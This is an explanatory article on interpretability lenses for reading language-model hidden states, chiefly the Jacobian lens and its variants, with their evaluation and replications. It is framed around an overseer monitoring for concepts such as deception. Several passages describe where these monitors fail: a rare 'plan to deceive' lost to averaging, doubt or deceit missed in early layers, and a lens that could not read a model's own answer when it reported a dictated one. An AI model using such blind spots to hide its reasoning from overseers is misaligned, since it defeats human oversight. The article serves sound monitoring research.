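Suppose a researcher adds a tiny amount to the first of the 4,096 numbers in one of Llama's hidden states, at layer ℓ and position t, and then runs the remaining layers. The final state at that position changes slightly, and so do the final states at later positions, because attention copies information forward. Earlier positions stay the same. Dividing the change in each number of a final state by the amount added gives a slope. Repeating this for all 4,096 numbers in the hidden state gives a square matrix of slopes for each pair of positions, t and t′.

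Gurnee and colleagues average these matrices over every position t, every position t′ from t onward, and 1,000 prompts of 128 tokens each. The prompts resemble the text on which models are first trained. The result is one matrix per layer:

J_ℓ = E[∂h_(final,t′) / ∂h_(ℓ,t)], with t′ ≥ t

Here E stands for the average and ∂ for a small change. The readout follows the general formula, with J_ℓ as the map:

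softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

In the toy model, if the later layers rotate every state by 90 degrees, J is that rotation, which is the correction the lens needed to read "lie".

Backpropagation, the procedure that finds slopes during training, gives the same matrix without the need to nudge the numbers one by one. One backward pass yields one row of every layer's matrix, so each prompt needs as many backward passes as the hidden state has numbers.

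### What averaging removes

A Jacobian from a single prompt reflects both the model's general tendency to say a word when a concept is active and how that prompt uses the concept. Suppose that in each of ten prompts, nudging a "France" direction raises the score of "France" by 1 and the score of the prompt's own answer by 3. The answers are all different, such as "Paris" for a question about capitals and "euro" for one about currencies. The answer ranks first in each prompt, but averaging over all ten gives each answer 0.3 and "France" 1, so "France" ranks first.

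The readout therefore lists words that the hidden state would tend to make the model say across many contexts, whether or not the model says them in this one. When Gurnee and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to "Count to five and introspect deeply", the model only counted. As it counted, the lens showed "halfway" and "done", which appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer.

The average includes later positions because models often compute information long before using it. Nanda gives the example of "Michael Jordan plays the sport of". At "Jordan", the model already looks up basketball, Chicago and other facts about the player, before the text shows which of them will be relevant. "Basketball" is unlikely to be the very next word but likely to appear a little later, so a method that measures effects on later words has a better chance of finding it.

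### A slope instead of a forecast

The tuned lens often shows "red" when the model has so far computed only "Mars". Nanda explains that a derivative should be less prone to this because it measures the effect of an increase too small to trigger new computation. It therefore mostly reflects what the model has already computed.

A small example shows the difference. Suppose a middle layer stores "Mars" as a number m, which is 2 at one percent of positions and 0 everywhere else. The later layers pass m on unchanged as the score of "Mars". They also compute "red", but only above a threshold: its score is 3(m − 1) when m is greater than 1, and 0 otherwise. A least-squares line for "red" has a slope of 1.5, because it has to run from 0 at m = 0 to 3 at m = 2. The derivative is 3 at the rare positions with "Mars" and 0 at all the others, so its average is 0.03. When m is 2, the two maps give these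 scores:

| Word | Score at the output | Least-squares map | Average derivative |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mars | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| red | 3 | 3 | 0.06 |

The least-squares map predicts the output perfectly and ranks "red" first. The average derivative predicts the output poorly, but it ranks "Mars" first, which is what the middle layer holds.

The same averaging may make the lens miss a concept that later layers put into words only in rare circumstances, because the average slope for those words is close to zero. A plan to deceive could be one such concept, since ordinary text contains few situations in which a model would mention it. A word like "fake" could still reveal the plan, but only if the model represents its own deceit in the same direction as the fakery described in ordinary text.

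### The J-space

Each row of W_U J_ℓ is a J-lens vector, the direction in the residual stream that the lens assigns to one token. Apart from the normalization, a token's score is the dot product of its J-lens vector with the hidden state. In the toy model, the J-lens vector for "lie" is (0,1), the direction in which the middle layer stores that concept, and the one for "dog" is (1,0).

A vocabulary has many more tokens than a hidden state has numbers, so a given hidden state can be built from J-lens vectors in endless ways. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space as the set of hidden states that are a weighted sum of at most k J-lens vectors, with no negative weights. They usually set k to 25 or less. With k = 1, the toy state (1,2) is outside the J-space. The nearest point inside is (0,2), twice the "lie" vector, which leaves a remainder of (1,0). With k = 2, the state is inside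 because it equals twice the "lie" vector plus the "dog" vector.

An algorithm called gradient pursuit finds the weights for a real hidden state by adding vectors step by step until it has k of them. This sparse decomposition is usually less repetitive than the ranked list. "Spider" and "spiders" can both rank near the top of the list because their vectors point in similar directions, but once the sum includes one of them, adding the other accounts for little more of the hidden state.

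The explainer *J-Space* describes how the figure of 25 was measured. The researchers kept adding vectors until the next one improved the approximation less than a random direction of the same size would. In the middle layers, the median was about 25 vectors, which together explain at most about 10 percent of the variance in hidden states. This is a share of the variance, not of the dimensions or the information, and swap experiments suggest that the model relies heavily on this small part. But most of what varies between hidden states, including grammar and bookkeeping about tokens, is outside the J-space.

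Gurnee and colleagues also define a distance between two such spaces to compare lenses. Two spaces count as close if they approximate the model's actual hidden states about equally well, even when they have no vectors in common. This makes sense for studying the model's structure, but it guarantees little for a monitor, because two lenses that are equally accurate by this measure could still attach different words to the same state.

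### Six sets of prompts with known answers

The six sets of prompts on which Gurnee and colleagues compared the lenses cover different kinds of intermediate concept, all with single-token names:

| Prompt set | What the lens should show | J-lens lead over the logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-step facts | the linking fact, such as "Mars" | small |
| Association | a theme that a passage evokes but doesn't name | small |
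| Multilingual | the English word for a concept in a foreign-language prompt | large |
| Order of operations | an intermediate result in a calculation | large |
| Poetry | the rhyme that the model is planning | large |
| Typo | the correct spelling of a misspelled word | large |

The measure is pass@k, the share of concepts that appear among the top k words at any layer. The researchers combined its values over a range of k into one score, which equals 1 if the concept always ranks first. They spaced the values of k logarithmically, so moving a concept from rank 100 to rank 10 counts as much as moving it from rank 10 to rank 1. The J-lens scored highest on all six sets.

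The J-lens's small lead on two of the sets may understate the difference in practice. Nanda points out that an intermediate concept often stays in the hidden state until late layers, where the logit lens also works well. A success at any layer counts, so finding the concept earlier doesn't raise the J-lens's score.

The more serious gap for a monitor is that pass@k measures only hits, so a lens that also showed "Mars" on prompts about cooking would score just as well. Nanda would like more data on how often such false positives occur. The comparison therefore supports choosing the J-lens over the other two for finding a concept, but it doesn't show how likely an alarm from the J-lens is to be correct.

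### How much text and computing time it takes

With only 10 prompts, the J-lens beat both other lenses, and using 1,000 improved it modestly further. The full set contains 128,000 tokens, about one five-hundredth of the text that Belrose and colleagues used to train a tuned lens. So little text can be enough because the lens measures how changes travel through the later layers, and much of that is similar from one text to the next, so the text doesn't have to include examples of each concept.

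Nanda and two collaborators used 25 prompts for their main replication. They also used four prompts to fit a lens for a Qwen model with 397 billion parameters, which took about an hour on eight GPUs. Researchers can skip the fitting for some open models because the public collection *Jacobian Lens* has ready-made lenses.

*Anthropic's J-Lens* (2026), a cost analysis by a research engineer, measured fitting time and error in more detail on GPT-2 medium, a small model with 24 layers. Fitting on 100 prompts took 40 minutes on one modest graphics processor. The error fell with the square root of the number of prompts. It was about four times as large at layer 4 as at layer 20, so layer 4 would need about 16 times as many prompts to reach the same precision.

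Running the lens all the time also adds computation. According to the same analysis, a full-vocabulary readout at one layer of GPT-2 medium adds about 17 percent to the computation for each token, and readouts at all 24 layers add about four times the model's own computation. The share per layer is lower in large models. Most of the added computation comes from scoring the whole vocabulary, so the engineer suggests scoring only a list of watched words. With the J-lens vectors for those words computed beforehand, each score takes one dot product. Watching 1,000 words at five layers adds less than 2 percent.

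To get this saving, however, an overseer has to pick the words beforehand and so has to guess which concepts matter, as with a probe. A softmax over only the watched words will make one of them look active even when none is relevant. Raw dot products avoid this, but they omit the normalization, so a threshold that works at one position may not work at another where the hidden state is larger.

### Poor predictions of the next token

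In most layers of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-lens readout is even further from the model's output than the uncorrected logit lens readout is. Gurnee and colleagues call this "a feature rather than a defect". They didn't build the lens to predict the output, and in their tests the directions that best predicted it differed from those that best revealed the steps leading to it.

This is a reasonable defense, but only because the lens did well on the six sets of prompts. A lens that didn't work would also predict the next token badly, so poor predictions on a new model don't show whether a J-lens works there. *J-Lens*, a post about a failed replication on GPT-2, reports that the logit lens outperformed the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small. Such a result is a warning, but a test with known intermediate concepts would be more informative.

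The same caution applies to a proposed correction. *Anthropic's J-Lens* found that a few directions dominate the matrix J in GPT-2 medium and give too much weight to grammar and punctuation. It replaced J with J + λI, where I is the identity matrix and λ is an adjustable number, and agreement with the next token improved at every layer. Some of this improvement was inevitable, because the lens turns into the logit lens as λ grows, and the logit lens was already better at this task. But at layer 12 the mixture scored 0.294 against the logit lens's 0.275, so the Jacobian contributed something of its own. The post recommends the correction for monitoring, but it judged quality by agreement with the next token. A correction that improves this agreement could also make the lens worse at showing information that the model doesn't output.

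### Which effects make up the average

Why should an average of slopes work as a translation at all? For normally distributed hidden states, J equals the least-squares map A that came up with the tuned lens, with y now standing for the average of the model's present and later final states. In general, according to *Short Horizons and Sparse Concepts*, the two differ by

A − J = E[(y − mean(y)) r(h)ᵀ]

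where r(h) measures how far the distribution of hidden states departs from a normal one around h, and is zero everywhere if the distribution is normal. In the "Mars" example, m takes only two values, which is far from normal, and the slopes for "red" are 1.5 and 0.03.

Even the best linear map has a second error, because the later layers don't act linearly. On Qwen3-8B, an open model, both errors shrink towards the output, which the paper offers as the reason the J-lens fails in early layers. That may be right, but it assumes that the least-squares map is the ideal. In the "Mars" example, the gap between the two maps is what keeps "red" from crowding out "Mars". The paper also adds the two errors together, although one is an error in predictions and the other is a difference between matrices. Its analysis therefore explains why J predicts later states badly from early layers, but not necessarily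 why the words it gives there make no sense.

The researchers also found that a few pairs of positions dominate the average. In some of these pairs, t′ is the same position as t or comes just after it. The others involve a few special positions that either affect many later ones or collect information from many earlier ones. When the researchers kept only the strongest 20 percent of pairs, the required concept appeared in the top ten at an average of 22.1 combinations of layer and position per prompt, up from 18.7. With only the strongest 1 percent, the figure fell to 16.5. Filtering helped most on multilingual prompts and didn't help on multi-step facts.

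It is less clear how much the later positions contribute. Gurnee and colleagues tested a version that measures only effects at the same position. Nanda concludes from the results that this version does only slightly better than the logit lens, so most of the J-lens's lead comes from later words. The experiments on Qwen3-8B instead suggest that same-position effects matter more. Keeping only those effects lowered the average from 18.7 to 17.1, while removing them lowered it to 15.0. The disagreement may not be real, because the models and measures differ and the Qwen3-8B comparison doesn't include the logit lens. Testing both versions on one model with both measures would settle it.

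Other choices seem to matter less. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gurnee and colleagues measure the effect on the second-to-last layer rather than the last, because including the last layer sometimes added noise to the readouts. They also tried medians instead of means, and a version that holds the attention weights fixed, so that a nudge can change what attention copies but not which positions it copies from. The results were similar, though fixing the attention weights could increase the effect of the lens's directions on the output.

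### The R-lens

Blank, Bhatia and Nanda (2026), in *R-Lens*, suspected that much of the noise in the J-lens's early-layer readouts comes from the backward pass, where errors can build up over dozens of layers. Their R-lens is computed the same way as the J-lens, except that some operations pass gradients backward differently, following an older method called layer-wise relevance propagation.

One of the changes concerns SiLU, a function in the feed-forward blocks of many models. It multiplies a number z by a factor between 0 and 1 that depends on z. At z = −2 the factor is about 0.12, so the output is about −0.24. The true slope there is −0.09, so a small increase in z lowers the output. The R-lens treats the factor as fixed and uses 0.12 as the slope. Multiplying 0.12 by −2 gives back the whole output of −0.24, which the true slope doesn't do. The R-lens also treats the divisor in the normalization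 step as fixed. Where the model multiplies two numbers, the R-lens gives each of them half the usual slope, since the full slopes would count the product twice.

The R-lens therefore measures roughly how much of the output each part of the hidden state accounts for, rather than the effect of a tiny nudge. The argument that a tiny nudge can't set off later computation doesn't automatically apply to it, so researchers need to check whether the words it shows at an early layer are present there.

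Blank, Bhatia and Nanda provide some evidence that they are. In "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", the R-lens showed "basketball" at layer 4, while the J-lens showed it only at layer 20. They also trained probes to tell apart ten concepts of one kind, such as ten athletes, and noted the earliest layer at which the probes were almost always right. The R-lens came much closer to that layer than the J-lens did. For landmarks, it was earlier than the probes, so the probes give only an approximate limit. In nearly all the models tested, removing the R-lens's directions for intermediate concepts also lowered answer accuracy more than removing the J-lens's did.

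On five sets of prompts like those of Gurnee and colleagues, the R-lens did better than the J-lens on all but the smallest model of each of the two types tested, and its lead grew with model size. The score is the share of layers at which the concept is in the top ten, so a lens can score higher by showing the same concepts at more layers, without finding any that the J-lens misses. The researchers say the R-lens is more useful for following a computation through the layers than for detecting whether a concept is present. In one exception, at the word "Verona", the R-lens ranked "Italy" first at around layer 5, while the J-lens ranked it below 1,000.

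The trend with model size also needs a caveat. DeepSeek-V4-Flash, the largest model, shows the biggest gain, but according to *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts*, the public release of the two lenses for eight models, the researchers tried several versions of the R-lens on it and released the one that read best. The J-lens had no comparable settings to adjust, so some of the gain may come from this search.

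In an outside comparison, *U-Space* (Braun, Loose and colleagues, 2026) found that the R-lens was no better than the J-lens in early layers at detecting when a model is unsure of its answer. The study combined the vectors for words such as "ambiguous" and "doubtful", subtracted those for words that express certainty, and tested how well the resulting score separated wrong answers from right ones at each layer of Qwen3.5-27B. The results for the two lenses rose and fell together. This may be because the study read the hidden state after the model had finished reasoning, and a judgment about a whole chain of reasoning may not form until the later layers. The result doesn't contradict the previous finding about "basketball", but an overseer shouldn't assume that a lens that finds facts in earlier layers also finds doubt or deceit in earlier layers.

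### Readouts that make no sense

Even in the middle layers, where the J-lens works best, some of its readouts are unintelligible. Gurnee and colleagues say this isn't typical, but they haven't measured how often it happens and don't know the cause. They suggest it could be noise from the averaging, concepts that have no single-token name, or real content that they fail to recognize.

In early layers, the J-lens often shows what Blank, Bhatia and Nanda call "trash tokens", such as rows of asterisks and stray word fragments. The R-lens reads the same hidden states but shows far fewer of these, so many of them must come from the J-lens itself. The words the R-lens shows instead are often of little use to an overseer, because they mostly restate the text. After "fourth", for example, it gave "fifth".

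The unintelligible words in the middle layers remain unexplained. If the choice of prompts were the main source of noise, going from 10 prompts to 1,000 should have reduced it about tenfold, yet scores on the six sets of prompts improved only modestly. This evidence is indirect because the scores count known concepts, not unintelligible words. Fitting two lenses on separate sets of prompts, as *Anthropic's J-Lens* did to estimate the error in the matrix, and comparing their readouts of the same hidden state would test this directly. Strange words that appear in only one readout are probably noise. Those that appear in both could come from an error of the linear approximation that both lenses share, or from something the model represents but no word in the vocabulary expresses. A monitor that discards every unintelligible readout would also discard any traces of such representations.

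## Which layers and which model families can be read

An overseer needs to know which layers of a model can be read, because a nonsensical readout may deserve a closer look if the layer usually gives meaningful ones, but is a product of the method if the layer never does. Researchers have mapped the readable layers most fully for Claude Sonnet 4.5, and other models differ from it a good deal.

### Four bands in Claude Sonnet 4.5

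*Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives depth as a percentage, from 0 at the first layer to 100 at the last, and samples 25 evenly spaced layers. The readouts fall into four bands:

| Depth | Jacobian lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|
| 0–33% | no meaningful words | no meaningful words |
| about 38–58% | intermediate concepts | mostly fragments |
| about 62–92% | intermediate concepts | many of the same concepts |
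| last few layers | the coming token | the coming token |

The gaps between the bands come only from the spacing between sampled layers. The tuned lens isn't in the table because it mostly shows the expected output throughout the middle layers.

In one test, Gurnee and colleagues told the model to work out 3² − 2 in its head while copying a sentence about a painting. In the middle of the word "crookedly", the J-lens showed "arithmetic" and "math", then "nine", then "seven" at successively later layers. In the last few layers, it showed the next token of the copied text.

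Agreement between the lenses is part of the evidence for the bands. In the first third of the model, the top words of any two lenses almost never matched on ordinary text. From 38 to 58 percent of the way through the model, the vectors that the J-lens and the logit lens assign to the same token went from nearly perpendicular to about 45 degrees apart (a cosine similarity of about 0.7), but their top words still rarely matched. From 62 percent on, the two readouts converged, and at the end all three lenses gave nearly the same list. The agreement at the end is unavoidable, because with few layers left to correct for, every lens comes close to the model's own output step. The disagreement in the first third is also only limited evidence, since one of the lenses could still be right.

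Comparing the geometry of the J-lens vectors across layers gives a similar result. Gurnee and colleagues computed the similarity between every pair of token vectors within each layer, then compared these patterns between layers. The layers formed three blocks, with boundaries about a third of the way through the model and shortly before the end. They caution that the boundaries are more gradual in some models, and that sampling only some of the layers makes the boundaries look sharper. In the middle block, the top word tended to stay the same across neighboring positions, as expected of a topic or a plan. This persistence mostly disappeared in the last layers.

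A monitor should therefore read the layers between roughly 38 and 92 percent of this model's depth. The last few layers add little, because the overseer can see the next token anyway.

### Is the first third empty or unreadable?

These statistics all come from lenses, so they can't show whether the early layers hold no content of this kind or hold it in a form the lenses can't read. Gurnee and colleagues leave the question open, but they ran one experiment that doesn't depend on a lens. In sentences such as "My sister has always wanted to visit ___", they replaced the input vector of a country's name with a mixture of two countries' vectors. They shifted the mixture gradually from one country to the other and measured where the resulting hidden state lay between the hidden states produced by each country's vector alone.

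In the early layers, the hidden state moved roughly in proportion to the mixture. From 38 percent depth, it stayed close to one country and then jumped to the other as the mixture changed. The model therefore does change at the depth where the J-lens becomes readable, but settling on one meaning there doesn't rule out readable content in earlier layers. When the input was a single country, the J-lens began to show its name after only a few layers, though this is weak evidence of early content because the name was the input token itself.

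The R-lens provides better evidence about the early layers, because on a prompt about Michael Jordan it showed "basketball" many layers before the J-lens did. The word isn't in the prompt, so in at least some cases the J-lens misses content that the early layers already hold. The lenses in *J-lens / R-lens / Template-lens artifacts* are for open models from the Qwen, Gemma and DeepSeek families, so it remains unknown whether the same is true of Claude.

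Averaging may be one reason for the misses. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, point out that an average Jacobian need not resemble any of the Jacobians that went into it, and they show this for four open models. They also work out which directions survive the averaging. For a direction v of length one,

size of J v = a(v) × ρ_τ(v) × ρ_c(v)

Here a(v) is the average size of the change that a small nudge along v causes in the final states. The other two factors, which lie between 0 and 1, measure how consistent the change is across later positions (ρ_τ) and across contexts (ρ_c).

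Suppose nudging a hidden state in some direction raises the score of "red" by 1 in three contexts out of four and lowers it by 1 in the fourth. The average size of the change is 1, but the average change is 0.5, so ρ_c is 0.5. If the contexts split evenly, ρ_c is 0, and the lens misses the direction, however strongly it affects the model's output. An early hidden state has more layers ahead of it, so context has more chances to change its effect. That would explain why the first third of the layers is unreadable, but the comparison of Jacobians in the four models starts from a layer halfway up, so it doesn't test this explanation.

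*Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026) describes a lens that might help. It sorts each layer's hidden states into eight clusters and averages the Jacobian separately within each cluster. If dependence on context is the problem, this lens should improve readings of the early layers most. For now, an overseer can't conclude anything from a word's absence in the projections of the first third of a model's layers.

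### Families that defeated the logit lens

The logit lens gave sensible readouts on GPT-2 in 2020 but did badly on several later model families, including GPT-Neo, BLOOM and OPT. Belrose and colleagues found that in BLOOM and OPT-125M, the smallest OPT model, the top word was often the input token in more than half of the layers.

Using the same matrix for input and output is not enough to cause this, because GPT-2 does so too, and its input token loses first place after a single layer.

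Belrose and colleagues attributed the poorer results on BLOOM and OPT to representational drift. This is plausible, but it requires drift to be greater in those models than in GPT-2, and their evidence for drift, including the success of the trained maps, doesn't show that. Nobody seems to have tested the explanation on BLOOM or OPT.

These model families date from 2021 and 2022, so the projections' failures on them mainly show that success on one family may not carry over to another.

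### From GPT-2 to 70 billion parameters

Pettyjohn, Sakarvadia and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Hidden States at Scale*, compared the logit lens with trained lenses on much larger models. A tuned lens for a model with d numbers per hidden state needs a matrix with d² entries at every layer. They replaced this matrix with I + BA, where I is the identity, B has 64 columns and A has 64 rows. For Llama 3.3 70B, this removes 98.4 percent of the parameters. This reduction let them train six lenses per layer, covering the outputs of attention and feed-forward blocks as well as the residual stream. They trained 74 lenses for GPT-2 small, 194 for Llama 3 8B and 482 for Llama 3.3 70B. They also ran eight training steps on a model with 405 billion parameters, which shows that the training can run at that size but not whether the lenses would work well.

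To save memory, they compared the lens's output with the model's on only part of the vocabulary. The top-token lens uses only the model's most likely tokens. The sampled lens, which they used by default in their applications, adds a random sample of the rest. For the two smaller models, they also trained a full tuned lens as a reference.

The researchers ran 200 toxic prompts and decoded the output of each attention head, one of the parallel units that make up a layer's attention block, with both the logit lens and the sampled lens. For each lens, they ranked the heads by the number of toxic words among the top 50. The rank correlation between the two lenses fell from 0.73 in GPT-2 to 0.12 in Llama 3 8B and 0.02 in the 70B model. These figures compare rankings of heads, not word lists from hidden states, so they don't by themselves show that the logit lens stops working in large models.

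Most heads produce few toxic words, so their order may be close to random, and these heads dominate the correlation. The lenses still agreed at the top of the ranking. In the 70B model, both gave the same top five heads. But the agreement didn't extend far below that. The top quarters of the two rankings shared 27 percent of their heads, when chance alone would give about 25 percent.

Even a complete breakdown in agreement wouldn't show which lens was wrong. The trained lenses also disagreed with each other. In Llama 3 8B, the sampled lens's ranking had a correlation of 0.41 with the top-token lens's and 0.26 with the full tuned lens's, although the last figure is probably too low because the full lens reads from a slightly different place. Choosing between them requires a test against the model's behavior. For Llama 3 8B, the researchers used each lens to pick 15 heads, and then either switched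 those heads off or subtracted a toxic direction from the attention output of the layers containing them:

| Lens that picked the heads | Change in toxicity, heads off | Change in toxicity, direction subtracted |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled | −16.7% | −17.6% |
| Top-token | +0.4% | −27.8% |
| Full tuned | −0.8% | −23.3% |
| Logit | −7.3% | −17.7% |

The logit lens came second in one test and scored about the same as the sampled lens in the other. Each result comes from a single run, and Pettyjohn and colleagues say that differences of a few points are noise. Still, the results in the table don't justify treating the trained lenses as ground truth and the logit lens as a poor approximation of it.

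Other tests against behavior also gave mixed results. In one, the researchers strengthened a missing fact in the hidden state, using each lens to choose the layer for the intervention. With a strong intervention on the 70B model, the layer chosen with the sampled lens gave 82 percent of the possible gain, compared with 66 percent for the logit lens. In another, they checked whether the directions that most affect a lens's readout also most affect the model's output. In GPT-2, the correlation was 0.71 for the full tuned lens and 0.40 for the logit lens. In the larger Llama 3 8B, every lens scored between 0.52 and 0.65, so the logit lens was closer to the others.

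The lenses also gave different prediction depths, the layer at which the top word settles. In GPT-2, the logit lens came within one layer of the full tuned lens on 45 percent of examples, and the two sets of depths were uncorrelated. In Llama 3 8B, the logit lens came that close on only 25 percent of examples. But the smaller trained lenses did so on only 31 to 38 percent, and the full tuned lens placed the settling point four to five layers earlier than the smaller ones did. The measured depth therefore depends partly on the lens, and a lens that predicts the output better may simply give an earlier depth.

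In 2023, the tuned lens was much better than the logit lens at detecting malicious prompts. But Pettyjohn and colleagues later found the two about equally good on the five easiest tasks in GPT-2 and Llama 3, and they suspect that the large gap was specific to the Pythia family.

### The Jacobian lens on open models

The J-lens has been tested less on models other than Claude. In *A review of Anthropic's global workspace paper*, Nanda reports a replication on Qwen 3.6 27B that supports the original paper's core claims but not every result. His team wrote new prompts for the six kinds of intermediate concept in the original comparison. The multilingual and typo results replicated. The association scores were low, but he counts them as a success because the test accepted only one answer and related words ranked well. On multi-step facts, swapping in a new answer always worked better than swapping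 the linking fact, perhaps because pairs such as France and Paris were too closely related. The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate, which Nanda says could be due to experimenter error or a less capable model.

An overseer of this Qwen model therefore has less reason to trust the J-lens on planned words or numbers than on translated concepts. The layer bands were also less distinct than in Claude, and the middle region looked like two or three overlapping bands.

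In the replication on GPT-2, the logit lens did better than the J-lens at all 11 layers tested in GPT-2 small and at nearly every layer of GPT-2 medium. But the main measure was how highly each lens ranked the model's own next token, which the J-lens isn't built to predict, so the result is weaker evidence against the J-lens than it first appears.

A second measure, the probability each lens gave to the tokens at the next five positions, should have suited the J-lens better because its average includes effects on later positions. The J-lens still did worse at every distance. In GPT-2 small, the gap was 8 to 9 natural-log units, so the J-lens gave these tokens roughly 3,000 to 8,000 times less probability. In GPT-2 medium, the gap was 5 to 7 units, and it was wider for later tokens than for the first.

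This result does count against the J-lens on GPT-2, but it only tests how well the lens predicts upcoming tokens. Most of those tokens are ordinary words, and a lens can rank concepts well even when its probabilities are badly scaled. Neither measure checks for a known intermediate concept, so the replication doesn't settle whether the J-lens can show one in GPT-2. The logit lens also works unusually well on this model, so a correction has little to improve.

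In *Silent Dissent*, Ni and Zou (2026) tested intermediate concepts directly in four open models. They asked questions such as "What is the capital of the country where the Sagrada Familia is located?", for which the model has to work out a linking fact, "Spain". After the model answered correctly, three scripted participants all gave the same wrong answer, and the model had to answer again. Ni and Zou looked for the linking fact in the hidden state just before the second answer. The table covers cases where the model gave in. Each score is how often the linking fact reached the top 100 words, minus how often an unrelated one did.

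| Model | Layers read | Approximate depth | J-lens | Logit lens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B | 23–30 of 32 | 72–94% | 0.85 | 0.06 |
| Qwen3.6-27B | 52–55 of 64 | 81–86% | 0.22 | 0.00 |
| Gemma-4-E4B | 32 and 34–40 of 42 | 76–95% | 0.24 | 0.05 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17–23 of 32 | 53–72% | 0.03 | below 0.03 |

The J-lens did better than the logit lens in every model, but its scores varied widely, and the smaller Qwen model was far easier to read than the larger one. Scores also changed when Ni and Zou hid the model's earlier answer from the transcript. Llama's rose from 0.03 to 0.25, while Qwen3.5-4B's fell from 0.85 to 0.43. Hiding the answer also changed which questions the models gave in on, so the scores with and without it cover different cases.

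The layers in the table partly reflect how the researchers chose them. For Qwen3.6-27B, their first rule, which required a high J-lens score, selected only layer 62. Their second rule, which required the J-lens to clearly beat the logit lens, selected layers 52 to 55. For Gemma, the second rule selected no layers because the linking fact appeared in both lenses at once near the output. The advantage of the J-lens depends on the top-100 cutoff. Without that cutoff, the logit lens also ranked the linking fact above the unrelated one, about as clearly as the J-lens in Qwen3.6-27B and slightly more clearly in Gemma.

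### Checks for a new model

The first checks are for programming errors. If M is the identity matrix, the J-lens must reproduce the logit lens exactly. A small manual change to a hidden state must change the final state as the computed slopes predict. The GPT-2 replication passed both tests, so a bug is unlikely to explain its result. The logit lens must also return the model's own output at the last layer. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026), which uses the logit lens to track when a model commits to an answer, reports a match of over 99 percent at that layer and rightly calls this a tautology.

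The lens also has to be fitted on the right model and suitable data. The public J-lens for Gemma was fitted on the base model, so Ni and Zou fitted a new one on the chat version they were testing. The first few positions of a text can distort the average, and Nanda's team left out the first four because their vectors were unusually large. In GPT-2 small, leaving out the first 32 positions improved the average rank of the correct next token in early layers from about 8,300 to about 400.

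The next step is to use prompts with known intermediate concepts that the model can work out. Ni and Zou kept a fact only if the model answered both steps and the combined question correctly, which left 3 to 9 percent of the facts, depending on the model. Scoring an unrelated concept on the same readouts roughly estimates the false positive rate, which pass@k doesn't measure. In Qwen3.5-4B, the unrelated concept reached the top 100 in 2 to 5 percent of cases.

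A lens can also score well by showing the same common words everywhere. In the GPT-2 replication, a J-lens with most of its matrix entries set to zero beat the logit lens at 7 of 11 layers. But across 60 prompts it produced only nine different top tokens, all of them filler. Counting distinct top tokens is an easy way to catch this.

A lens that reads one type of content may fail on another, so a monitor for deception needs test cases that involve deception. Ni and Zou first tried to read the letter of a multiple-choice answer. They had a coordinator tell the model which letter to report, regardless of the model's own answer, and checked whether the lens ranked the model's own letter first. It did so in none of 1,000 cases. Linking facts were readable in some of the same models, so a team that had tested only those facts might have trusted the lens to read letters too.

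The layers and the cutoff for how many top words to count should be chosen using different examples from those in the final test, since the best of many combinations will look good partly by luck. Ni and Zou recorded their choices before running each model's test. They had planned to count only the top 10 words, but no layer met their standard on the development examples for Qwen3.5-4B, so they counted the top 100 instead. A monitor limited to the top 10 would have missed much of what they found.

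A second method can reveal what the logit lens misses, provided that it doesn't share the lens's weaknesses. *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* reports at least 99.2 percent agreement between the logit lens and a tuned lens trained on 30 examples. This is weak support for the logit lens, because both use the same output matrix and so little training may have left the tuned lens almost identical to the logit lens. Patchscopes, a method that copies a hidden state into another prompt and lets the model put it into words, agreed with the logit lens on only about 76 percent of reasoning steps at middle depth. In nearly all the other cases, Patchscopes found the correct answer and the logit lens didn't. The lens may have missed those answers, or the model may have worked them out while processing the copied state. Testing prompts where the hidden state can't yet contain the answer would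 help tell these apart, because Patchscopes should find no answer there if it only reads what the state contains.

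## Does the model use the concepts that the lens shows?

A lens can correctly decode a concept that the model isn't using to work out its answer. Suppose a model reads a passage in Spanish and stores the language in its hidden state as a number, m. If no later layer reads m, it can't affect that work. But layers add to the residual stream rather than overwriting it, so m still reaches the output matrix, where it slightly raises the score of "Spanish". An overseer who saw the lens show "Spanish" could correctly infer that the state carries the concept, but not that the model is using it.

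This is a problem for the J-lens too, although its map measures effects on the output. Those effects are on the model's tendency to say "Spanish", and they don't show whether the model uses the language to work out something else, such as the name of a famous author who wrote in it. *Beyond the Training Horizon* (2026), a study of models that run the same layers repeatedly, calls a high logit lens score "representational rather than causal evidence".

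 Causal evidence comes from interventions on the hidden state, such as ablation, swapping and activation patching.

### Ablation, swapping and patching

Ablation removes a direction from the hidden state. If v is the direction, scaled to length one, the new state is

h − (h · v) v

Suppose a hidden state has three numbers: the first measures "spider", the second "ant" and the third everything else. Ablating "spider" turns (2,0,5) into (0,0,5). Researchers then measure how much the output changes, often as a KL divergence. A large change shows that the direction matters, but not that it means "spider", because removing any important part of the state can spoil the answer.

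Swapping replaces one concept with another, which allows a more specific prediction. In the example, it gives (0,2,5). If the model is working out how many legs the animal has, its answer should change from 8 to 6 instead of just getting worse. In a real model, the vectors for "spider" and "ant" overlap, so Gurnee and colleagues first find the pair of weights, c, that best accounts for the state as a mixture of the two. With the two vectors as the columns of a matrix V, the new state is

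h + α V(σ(c) − c)

where σ exchanges the two weights and α is the strength of the swap, normally 1. At double strength, the example becomes (−2,4,5), with a negative amount of "spider". The model may never produce such a state by itself, so a success at double strength is somewhat weaker evidence.

Activation patching copies a whole hidden state from one run into another. In *Answer, Assemble, Ace*, Wiegreffe, Tafjord and colleagues (2024) used it on multiple-choice questions such as "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?" They ran Olmo 7B Instruct, an open 32-layer model, once with "yellow" as option A and once with "yellow" as option B. Then they repeated the first run, replaced the hidden state at the last position of one layer with the state from the second run, and checked which letter the model preferred. Repeating this for every layer showed that layer 24 played the key role in choosing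 the letter. Patching doesn't need a lens, so it can serve as an independent check on one. But because it replaces the whole state, it shows where the model holds the information and not which concept carries it.

### The tuned lens test of 2023

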